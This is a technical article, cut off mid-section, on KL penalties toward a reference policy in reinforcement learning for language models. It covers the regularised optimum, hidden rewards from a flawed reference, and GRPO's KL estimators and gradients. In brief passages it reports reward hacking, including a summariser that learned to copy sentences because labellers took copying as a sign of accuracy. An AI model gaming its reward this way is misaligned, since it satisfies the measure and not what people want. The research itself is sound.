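# Regularising towards a reference policy when the optimal policy is unknown

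## What the penalty does and what cannot be observed

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take, or of each answer a language model might write to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward, a number that scores each action or answer. Many training methods also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy. The reference is usually something that already behaves tolerably, such as a network trained to copy a human demonstrator or a language model before reinforcement learning. Practitioners add the penalty because the reward is nearly always a rough measure of what people want, and training on it alone tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what they want.

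The reference policy stands in for a policy that is unavailable. When the aim is to imitate a demonstrator, the reference is a copy fitted to recordings, because nobody can ask the demonstrator what they would do in every situation. Nobody can compute the policy that would best serve people's true preferences either, so a language model that writes sensible text is used instead. The penalty measures distance to this substitute, so its usefulness depends on how the substitute relates to the policy it replaces, which mostly cannot be observed.

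The penalty came into sequence modelling through music generation. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that obeyed rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it, so that the tuned network would retain what it had learned from data. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with a reward learned from people's choices among texts. They used it partly to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the texts on which the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because people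 judged only how cheerful or vivid a continuation was and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt, and let y stand for any possible answer to it. The learned policy gives y the probability π(y), the reference gives it π_ref(y), and the answer earns the reward r(y). Training maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

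where E_π means the average over answers drawn from π. The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same answers, of the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. The weight β, always positive, sets the price of one nat in units of reward.

The KL divergence is averaged over the learned policy's own answers, so it penalises adding answers the reference rarely gives much more than dropping answers the reference often gives. If a policy gives, half the time, an answer that the reference would produce once in a million tries, the divergence is about 6 nats. If a policy drops half of what the reference would write and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Many papers call this direction the reverse KL and use forward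 KL for the average over the reference's answers, though some swap the names. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, see this asymmetry as the attraction for safety, because a bad outcome that is very unlikely under the reference must stay very unlikely under the learned policy for the divergence to stay small.

A training team can fix β, or it can choose a target divergence from the reference policy and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did both. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target (6 nats for vivid description, 10 for cheerful text) and used a controller that raised or lowered β by at most 2 percent per update until the policy reached it. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about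 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The quantities in square brackets are positive but do not sum to one over all answers. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which defines a proper policy:

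π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* back into the objective yields

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique maximiser, called the regularised optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive it this way in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Zhao (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *From Approximation to Emergence* and adds a condition on support: if the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can make that probability positive in the optimum. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

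The last formula for J shows that any policy π scores exactly β KL(π || π*) below the best attainable score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider this form the better description of training. They treat the reference as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior that training approximates. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats training reasoning models as minimising a divergence from π*.

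In a simple example, three possible answers, A, B and C, have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the reference policy. At β = 1, their unnormalised weights are 0.7, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing these weights by their sum, 1.98, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
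| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Altered reference | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Optimum at β = 1 with the altered reference | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Halving β nearly doubles the share of C, but changing the reference has a larger effect. The altered reference moves nine percentage points from C to A, a shift that would be hard to notice in a sample of a few dozen answers. The optimum's probability for C nevertheless falls from 0.37 to 0.05, although C is still the best answer by the same margin. This happens because the log-odds of C against A under π* equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. When the reference's odds are 7 to 1 against C, C overtakes A once β drops below 1.03; when they are 79 to 1, β has to drop below 0.46. As β grows without limit, the optimum returns to the reference, and as β approaches zero, it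 concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference can produce.

### Why the optimum stays unknown

The example specified the rewards. In practice, the true reward, which would score answers by what people actually want, is unknown, and people supply comparisons between answers instead. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, is the usual way to link these comparisons to rewards. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Under this model, people would prefer C to B 73 percent of the time in the example, and C to A 88 percent of the time. Fitting the model to a set of choices amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards,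 as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. This does not affect the regularised optimum, because a constant added to every answer's reward for a given prompt cancels against Z.

Other errors in the fitted reward do not cancel. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60 percent of four-way choices, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38 percent of the choices about sentiment. In their summarisation experiments, the labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to summaries written by people 96 percent of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and the team suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The reward fitted to those labels matched the labellers' choices well but was a poor measure of summary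 quality.

A policy trained to perfection on a fitted reward is optimal for that reward, but it generally differs from π*. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the exact shortfall as β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to π*. Nobody can calculate this value outside a simulation, because π* is unknown.

The normalising sum Z would be an obstacle even if the reward were known. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so Z has about 10^113 terms for continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. In one experiment they used a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, and approximated π* by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The trained policy fell well short of the estimated optimum after two million training continuations, and longer training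 closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the comparison would have needed too many samples, because the reference almost never produces the continuations that dominate π*.

Training does not require the normalising constant Z. The reward and log-ratio of each sampled answer are enough to improve the policy, although estimating the divergence from samples has its own pitfalls. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also avoids computing Z, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Neither method provides the probabilities of π*, so the trained policy cannot be checked against them.

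### Policies that are easy to confuse

Six policies appear in the methods that follow. Papers often use one word for several of them.

| Policy | What it is | What a training team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, π | The policy that training updates | Sample from it and compute its probabilities |
| Reference policy, π_ref | The fixed policy inside the penalty | Sample from it and compute its probabilities |
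| Trusted policy, τ | The policy the reference imitates, such as a person's | Read a finite record of its behaviour |
| Data-generating policy | The policy that wrote the answers in a dataset | Read the answers; query the policy only if its identity is known and it is still available |
| Regularised optimum, π* | The maximiser of true reward minus the penalty | Approach it by training on an estimated reward |
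| Unpenalised reward maximiser | A policy confined to the highest-reward answers | Chase it by setting β to zero |

The most important distinction is between the reference and the trusted policy. A team can compute the probability that the reference assigns to any answer, but may know very little about how faithfully the reference reproduces the person it is modelled on. The theoretical literature tends to treat only the reward as unknown. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), for instance, studies a learner that has a known reference and must discover the reward from noisy observations. This setting simplifies proofs but leaves out the question of whether the reference was the right policy to stay near.

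In the simplest recipe for preference training, one supervised model writes the pairs of answers that people compare and then serves as the reference, so the reference and the data-generating policy are the same. The two differ when a team downloads somebody else's preference data. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the source model in this case, so they fitted a new reference to the preferred answers in the dataset to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source model.

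Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or splits it among several if they tie. This happens even when the reward records human preferences perfectly, so the collapse comes from the objective and is not evidence of a faulty reward. In the three-answer example, the unpenalised maximiser always gives C, while the regularised optimum at β = 1 gives C a little over a third of the time. Learning algorithms can also rank differently depending on whether they are judged by plain reward or against the regularised optimum. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that an algorithm whose shortfall against the regularised optimum grows very slowly may still do poorly on plain reward.

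Since π* depends on π_ref, two teams with identical true rewards but different references have different optima, and "the best policy under people's preferences" has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a reference and a β. Which reference is suitable depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the purpose is to keep the learned reward valid, the reference should resemble the policy that generated the data. If it is to supply coherence or caution that the reward leaves out, the reference must have those qualities itself, so it should resemble a trusted policy. If it is only to keep outputs varied, almost any spread-out reference will do. Ziegler and colleagues used one model for all these purposes. In their offline experiments, that model had also written the answers that people compared, so it met the first requirement.

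### An error in the reference acts as a hidden reward

Suppose the policy a team would like to stay near is the trusted policy τ, and the policy it has is the reference. For any answer, the log-ratio to the reference is the log-ratio to τ minus a correction:

log(π/π_ref) = log(π/τ) − log(π_ref/τ).

Averaging over answers drawn from π, multiplying by −β and adding the expected reward gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[r + β log(π_ref/τ)] − β KL(π || τ).

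The two sides are equal for every π, provided τ gives some probability to any answer π or π_ref might give. Dymetman's proof of the closed form contains the same subtraction of two divergences. The identity shows that a faulty reference can be treated as a faulty reward, because training against π_ref with reward r is the same problem as training against the trusted policy τ with reward r + β log(π_ref/τ). The extra term is positive where the reference gives an answer more probability than τ does, and negative where it gives less.

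Earlier work already treats the reference as a reward. The simplest version of *Sequence Tutor* added the frozen network's log-probability for each note to the music-theory score, and Korbak and colleagues rewrite the penalised objective in a similar way. The identity further separates that reward into the part a trusted policy would also have supplied and the part that is error.

In the three-answer example, a careful person's trusted policy might give answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The imperfect copy used as the reference might give them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Perhaps C is a confident medical answer that the fitted reward scores highly but the person has reasons to avoid. At β = 1, the hidden reward is −0.12 for A, zero for B and +2.30 for C, which more than doubles C's nominal reward of 2. Training against the copy produces C 37 percent of the time, compared with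 5 percent when training against the trusted policy.

The team would see little of this in its measurements. The penalty it records, KL(π || π_ref), is 0.34 nats. The learned policy's divergence from the trusted policy is 1.15 nats, and the difference of roughly 0.8 is the hidden reward averaged over the learned policy's answers. The team would have wanted an objective that takes the penalty against the trusted policy. On that objective, the learned policy scores −0.13 and the trusted policy scores 0.22, so training has done worse than leaving the trusted policy alone, even though the recorded objective has gone up.

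Comparing the copy with the demonstrations would not have revealed the problem either. Behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions, makes KL(τ || π_ref) small. This divergence is an average over the demonstrator's actions, and here it is 0.07 nats, about a tenth of the average error over the learned policy's actions. The two averages use the same log-ratio with opposite signs, but they weight it differently because C makes up 1 percent of the demonstrator's answers and 37 percent of the learned policy's. Fifty demonstrations have a 60 percent chance of containing no C, in which case the copy's probability for C comes only from how the network generalises from A and B.

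Raising β, the usual remedy when a team distrusts its reward, does not change this error. The ordinary reward appears in the exponent of π* as r/β, so it shrinks as β grows. The hidden reward already has a factor of β, which cancels when divided by β and leaves log(π_ref/τ). A very large β therefore removes the influence of the ordinary reward and returns the reference policy with all its mistakes.

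The opposite error can also occur, and it loses a good answer. If the trusted policy gives C a tenth of the time and the copy gives it once in a hundred, the hidden reward for C is −2.30 and its total reward drops to −0.30, below that of A. This is the same case as the altered reference in the earlier table, described relative to the trusted policy.

The gap has no upper bound. Cohen and colleagues give a two-action example in which the trusted policy never takes one of the actions, the reference takes it with small positive probability, and the learned policy is identical to the reference. The recorded penalty is zero and the imitation error can be made arbitrarily small, but the divergence from the learned policy to the trusted one is infinite.

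## Estimating the log-ratio from samples: the KL term in GRPO

We cannot compute the KL penalty exactly during training, even when the reference is fixed and fully known. The KL divergence is an average over every answer the policy could write, and there are infinitely many because answers can be any length. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) see no prospect of an efficient exact algorithm for neural language models.

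A team can still compute the log-ratio of any one answer. The model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of their log-ratios. Training samples some answers from the policy, computes a number from each log-ratio and averages the numbers to estimate the divergence. Several formulas for this number would work as estimates, but they are not interchangeable once training takes their derivatives.

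### Three estimators

John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning researcher, compared three estimators in a blog post that he never published formally but that many practitioners follow. Let u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for an answer y sampled from the policy. Then

K1 = −log u,

K2 = ½ (log u)²,

K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average over answers sampled from the policy is the KL divergence by definition, so it is unbiased. A single value can still be negative, because the reference gives some answers more probability than the policy does.

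K3 adds the term u − 1, a control variate, to K1. This term averages to zero over the policy's answers, because Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so K3 is unbiased too. The term reduces noise because u − 1 is high for the answers where −log u is low. K3 is also never negative, since log u never exceeds u − 1. K2 comes from a Taylor expansion and is biased, although the bias is small when the two policies are close.

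Suppose the policy gives each of two answers, A and B, half the time, while the reference gives A 90 percent of the time.

| | A | B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| K1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| K3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence of 0.511 nats, but K3 has less than a third of K1's spread. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports a similar pattern with 100 possible answers. K2 and K3 were more accurate than K1 in small samples, but in large samples K2's bias made it the least accurate.

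K3 loses this advantage when the policies are far apart, because u has no upper limit. If there are only two possible answers, and the policy gives one of them once in a thousand tries while the reference gives it half the time, u is 500 for that answer. K3 is then 493 for the rare answer and 0.19 for the other. A thousand samples have a 37 percent chance of missing the rare answer, in which case the estimate is 0.19, while the true divergence is 0.69.

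Amini and colleagues observed this in a version of GPT-2 that they trained to write positive film reviews. They estimated its divergence from the original model on 512 prompts, with 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem with K3 came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained model almost never did. They attribute K3's low average to numerical instability in computing u, but sampling too few negative reviews would also lower it.

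### GRPO and the two places for a penalty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The group average replaces the second network that an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs to predict the expected score. Both methods clip the update, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability.

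The two methods also apply the penalty in different places. PPO subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token, and training then treats the result as a plain score, like any other reward. GRPO leaves the reward alone and subtracts β times K3 from the training objective, so the software differentiates K3 with respect to the network's parameters. Practitioners call these putting the penalty "in the reward" and "in the loss", the loss being the quantity that training minimises.

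### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which is its rate of change with respect to the network's parameters. Write ∇ for this gradient and k(y) for any unbiased estimator. The divergence is Σ π(y)k(y), and both factors depend on the parameters. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the product rule gives

∇KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[k(y) ∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇k(y)].

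The first average accounts for changes in how often the policy gives each answer. A penalty in the reward produces only this average, because policy-gradient training multiplies each answer's score by ∇log π(y). The second average accounts for changes in the value of k at each answer, and a penalty in the loss produces only this one. Each placement therefore omits one of the two averages, and the effect of the omission depends on the estimator.

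With K1, ∇k is ∇log π(y), because the reference does not change. Its average over samples from π is Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Using K1 in the reward omits this term and therefore still gives the correct gradient on average. Using K1 in the loss gives only this term, which adds noise to the gradient without moving the policy towards the reference on average.

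The gradient of K2 is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, the same quantity that is averaged when K1 is in the reward. Using K2 in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

K3 has gradient (1 − u) ∇log π. The part without u averages to zero as before, which leaves

−E_π[u ∇log π] = −E_{π_ref}[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref || π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos point out that it comes entirely from the control variate, which was included only to reduce noise. Multiplying u − 1 by a constant c would keep the estimate unbiased for any c, but it would also multiply this gradient by c. With c = 0, the penalty would disappear from training, while the average recorded divergence would stay the same.

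Putting k3 in the reward gives the remaining term of the product rule, which is the intended gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL. The two-answer case shows all the combinations, with π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the logit θ is the only adjustable number. Training moves θ against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises π(A) towards the reference's 0.9.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient in θ | What it follows |
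|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.549 | Reverse KL, as intended |
| K2 in the loss | −0.549 | Reverse KL, as intended |
| K3 in the loss | −0.400 | Forward KL |
| K3 in the reward | −0.149 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Nothing |

Including K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. If the reference gives A 90 percent of the time and the policy gives it only 10 percent of the time, K3 is 5.80 for A and 1.31 for B. Subtracting these values from the reward therefore penalises A more than B, and the expected gradient is +0.40 instead of the correct −0.40. In this example, the gradient has the wrong sign when the policy gives A less than about 27 percent of the time, and K3 for A keeps growing as A becomes rarer.

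### The optimum under K3 in the loss

A team that only wanted to copy the reference would reach the same policy with the forward or the reverse KL. With a reward in the objective, the two have different optima. Tang and Munos give the one for the forward KL as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example from the previous section, at β = 1, λ is about 2.19. The optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51, compared with 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 under the intended penalty.

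The gap is much wider for answers that the reference almost never gives. Suppose one answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and all the others have equal rewards. Under the intended penalty, the policy gives the rare answer more than half of its probability only if that answer's reward is more than 13.8β higher than the rest. Under the forward KL, the reward only has to be more than 2β higher, and this threshold barely depends on how rare the answer was. The forward KL averages over the reference's answers, and the rare one hardly ever appears among them. Raising its probability to one half therefore adds only 0.69 nats to the forward KL, because the probability of every other answer is halved. The intended penalty would add about 6 nats.

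Cohen and colleagues based their safety argument for the reverse KL on that asymmetry, and using K3 in the loss removes it. Training still has to sample a rare answer before it can reinforce it, which may take a long time. The forward KL does discourage the policy from dropping answers, since it grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer that the reference often gives approaches zero. A team that wants a penalty mainly to keep outputs varied might reasonably prefer this direction.

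### Effects on later tokens

The calculations so far treat an answer as one choice. GRPO instead computes K3 separately for each token and adds up the results, which introduces another error. The divergence between two language models is the expected sum of their token-level divergences over an answer sampled from the policy. An early token affects this sum through its own log-ratio and by changing the context for every later token. The correct gradient therefore multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, but a token-level loss keeps only the token's own log-ratio.

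In a simple example, an answer has two tokens, and the policy and the reference each begin it with "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5. Their distributions for the second token are the same after "no" but differ after "yes" as in the two-answer table, with a divergence of 0.511 nats. The divergence for the whole answer is half of that, 0.255 nats, and the policy could reduce it by beginning with "yes" less often. The correct gradient with respect to the logit for "yes" is 0.128, but a token-level loss gives a gradient of zero because the policy and the reference have the same distribution for the first token.

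With K3 in the loss, each position contributes the gradient of a forward KL, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a forward KL between whole answers would use text from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, warn that when the updates do not follow the gradient of any objective, nothing guarantees stable behaviour near an optimum.

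### Evidence from training runs

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a table of 100 possible answers, where they could compute the exact gradient and optimum. Each update used four sampled answers. When they trained only to reduce the divergence, it rose with K1 in the loss because the updates made the policy drift randomly. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient. They then added random rewards and measured the distance to the regularised optimum. With the correct gradient, this distance shrank as they raised the number of samples per update from 4 to 64. With K3 in the loss, the distance levelled off, and the policy approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

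Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the right answer. Using K1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence, as expected of a penalty that has no effect. Using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays this close to its reference, and that long training runs might make them differ.

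The second experiment started far from the reference. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model solely by minimising the divergence on text the smaller model wrote. Using token-level K3 in the loss did little to reduce the divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The gradient that included effects on later tokens reduced it faster, and variance reduction, such as subtracting the average log-ratio of the other answers in the batch, sped this up further.

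Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in both placements, on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on the same set of mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, always sampling from the current policy. They measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and on out-of-domain questions in college physics, chemistry and biology.

| Configuration | Result in training |
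|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Llama unstable at every β except 0.1; Qwen stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, with conflicting statements about 0.1 |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse of both models at every β |

The collapse with K3 in the reward fits the reversal in the two-answer example, although Shah and colleagues attribute it more generally to high bias and variance. They suspect that added noise caused the instability with K1 in the loss. The K1 runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty, which is consistent with the penalty having an expected gradient of zero.

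K3 in the loss stayed stable despite its bias, probably because at each position it still pulls the policy towards the reference. But it scored lower than K1 in the reward on all the tests. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain from using K1 in the reward was 6.21 percent in-domain and 19.06 percent out-of-domain for Qwen, and 15.94 percent in-domain and 3.65 percent out-of-domain for Llama. In the trained Qwen models, K3 in the loss had kept the forward KL lower and K1 in the reward had produced less varied output, but Shah and colleagues did not think either difference explained the scores.

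These gains may overstate the benefit of the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues compared the configurations at equal β, but at the same β the two penalties differ in strength as well as direction. Both also scored better at lower β, so a weaker effective penalty could explain part of the gain. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the divergence reached, and the two penalties were hard to tell apart. However, they used a β of 0.001, fifty times smaller than the smallest value Shah and colleagues used.

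Another test by Shah and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the gradient matters. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the full product rule, and in the two-answer case the two contributions, −0.149 and −0.400, add up to the correct −0.549. They trained Qwen with K3 in both places at β = 0.1 and did the same with K1. Both versions outperformed K3 in the loss alone, and K3 in both places had the best out-of-domain results. The two K3 runs used the same estimator, so the missing gradient term made the difference, though here too the full gradient has a different strength from the partial one.

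These experiments did not include K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares it with K1 and K3 in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in without a fixed left-to-right order. These models do not provide the usual token probabilities, so the estimators use an approximate log-probability for the whole answer. K3 then contains u, the exponential of the whole answer's log-ratio, which is about 22,000 if the reference's log-probability is higher by 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens. On Sudoku puzzles, the reward stayed low with K3, while with K1 it rose early and then fell to zero. K2 gave steady learning and the highest final reward.

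### Samples from an older policy

All the gradients above assume that the sampled answers come from the policy being updated. But large training systems usually generate a big batch of answers, split it into smaller batches and update the policy after each one, so most updates use answers from an older policy, π_old. If π_old gives A and B half the time each and the current policy has moved to 0.7 and 0.3, averaging K3 over the old samples gives 0.233 nats, while the true divergence from the reference is 0.154.

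The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight w = π/π_old, so that samples count in the proportions the current policy would produce. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that GRPO uses such weights for the reward but not for the penalty. DeepSeek (2025) added the missing weight in its model DeepSeek-V3.2, so the penalty on each token became w · K3.

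The weight also repairs the bias in the gradient. π_old is fixed, so the whole dependence on the current policy now sits inside the formula, where the software can differentiate it. Differentiating w · K3 gives

w [(u − 1 − log u) + (1 − u)] ∇log π = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

The terms in u cancel, leaving the weighted form of the correct token-level gradient. This works even when the samples are fresh and w equals 1, because the derivative of w is still nonzero.

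DeepSeek made the change mainly because of tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference, 0.1 under the old policy and 0.001 under the current policy. Such tokens are still common in the old samples, and the uncorrected K3 multiplies their ∇log π by 1 − u, which is −499 here. With the weight, the multiplier is 0.01 × log(0.002), or about −0.06. According to DeepSeek, the large multipliers had produced noisy updates that built up and degraded later samples.

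The corrected estimate, which DeepSeek describes as unbiased, is unbiased only for the divergence at a single token given the text before it. That text still comes from the old policy, and the loss leaves out effects on later tokens. A full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in an answer. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1 percent more probable, the product would be about 21,000. Shah and colleagues consider the resulting variance a serious obstacle for long answers.

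KL penalties in the reward have a related problem. Amini and colleagues found that common PPO libraries weight the samples correctly but keep using the old policy's log-ratio, log(π_old/π_ref). The resulting KL estimate is too low by KL(π || π_old), which is small as long as clipping keeps the two policies close.

An importance weight is only as accurate as its denominator, which can be wrong for reasons unrelated to learning. Many systems discard improbable tokens when they generate answers, for example by sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.45 is then sampled half the time, so its weight is 0.9 before any update. DeepSeek stores the list of permitted tokens and applies it to the current policy during training, so that both policies are restricted to the same set. Its models also route each token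 through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the route sometimes differs between the generation and training software. DeepSeek therefore records the route and reuses it in training, which it found crucial for stability.

To handle answers that remain too far out of date, DeepSeek drops the reward term for any answer with a negative advantage whose average log-ratio of the old policy to the current one exceeds a threshold. It reports that the best strength of the KL penalty varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results.

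The practical effect of the missing weight is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues built a family of methods with correct weights and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Their best version scored 52 percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 41 percent for GRPO. Their methods also used different clipping, left out prompts that were too easy or too hard, and periodically updated the reference policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the weight alone. They also tested both directions of the KL with correct weights. The forward KL had the higher best score on the 2024 AIME, and the reverse KL had the higher best score on the 2025 AIME.

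Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice and note that K3 is exactly the KL divergence for quantities that need not sum to one. Tang and Munos call the forward KL in GRPO a bug, because its implementers meant to penalise the reverse KL. These views are compatible. A forward-KL penalty can be useful to a team that chooses it knowingly, but a team that chose β for the reverse KL has trained towards a different optimum from the one it intended.

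Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers while others update the policy. All of the configurations have biased gradients under these conditions. On an arithmetic puzzle task, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each still kept a 4-billion-parameter model stable in settings where training without a penalty was unstable. The other two configurations were unstable, as they had been with fresh samples. So an imperfect estimate of the distance to the reference can still stabilise training, provided its gradient moves the policy towards the reference on average.

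### Summing over the vocabulary

Much of the noise in K1 and K3 comes from using only the token that the policy happened to sample at each position. The model has already computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a program can calculate the exact token-level divergence at that position:

Σ_v π(v | text so far) log[π(v | text so far)/π_ref(v | text so far)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues add these exact values along each sampled answer. Only the preceding text is then random. Statisticians call this replacement of a random quantity by its conditional average Rao–Blackwellisation, and it can never increase the variance. The estimate is unbiased and, unlike K1, never negative. Amini and colleagues also derive a gradient that includes the effect of earlier tokens on later ones, which a token-level loss omits.

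In their film-review experiment, the Rao–Blackwellised estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt. They then did 18 training runs with its gradient and 18 with K1's, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the runs that no other run beat on both reward and divergence, 76 percent used the Rao–Blackwellised gradient. Among those with a divergence below 5 nats, the share was 95 percent. Results also varied less between repeated runs with the Rao–Blackwellised gradient.

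Computing the exact sum takes the same order of time as the single-token estimators, but far more memory. With GPT-2's vocabulary, an answer of 1,000 tokens requires about 50 million probabilities from each model, while K1 and K3 require 1,000. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduce the memory needed by summing over only the k most probable tokens, which account for most of the probability. Their estimator, TIKE, also includes the importance weight for samples from an older policy. Dropping the remaining tokens introduces some bias, but Wang and colleagues found that TIKE stayed close to the exact sum and that its gradients varied much less than those of the single-token estimators.

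## References learned from demonstrations: robot control and Diplomacy

Behaviour cloning starts from a record that pairs each situation s, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pieces on a board, with the action a that the demonstrator took there. A program then looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

Σ −log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs.

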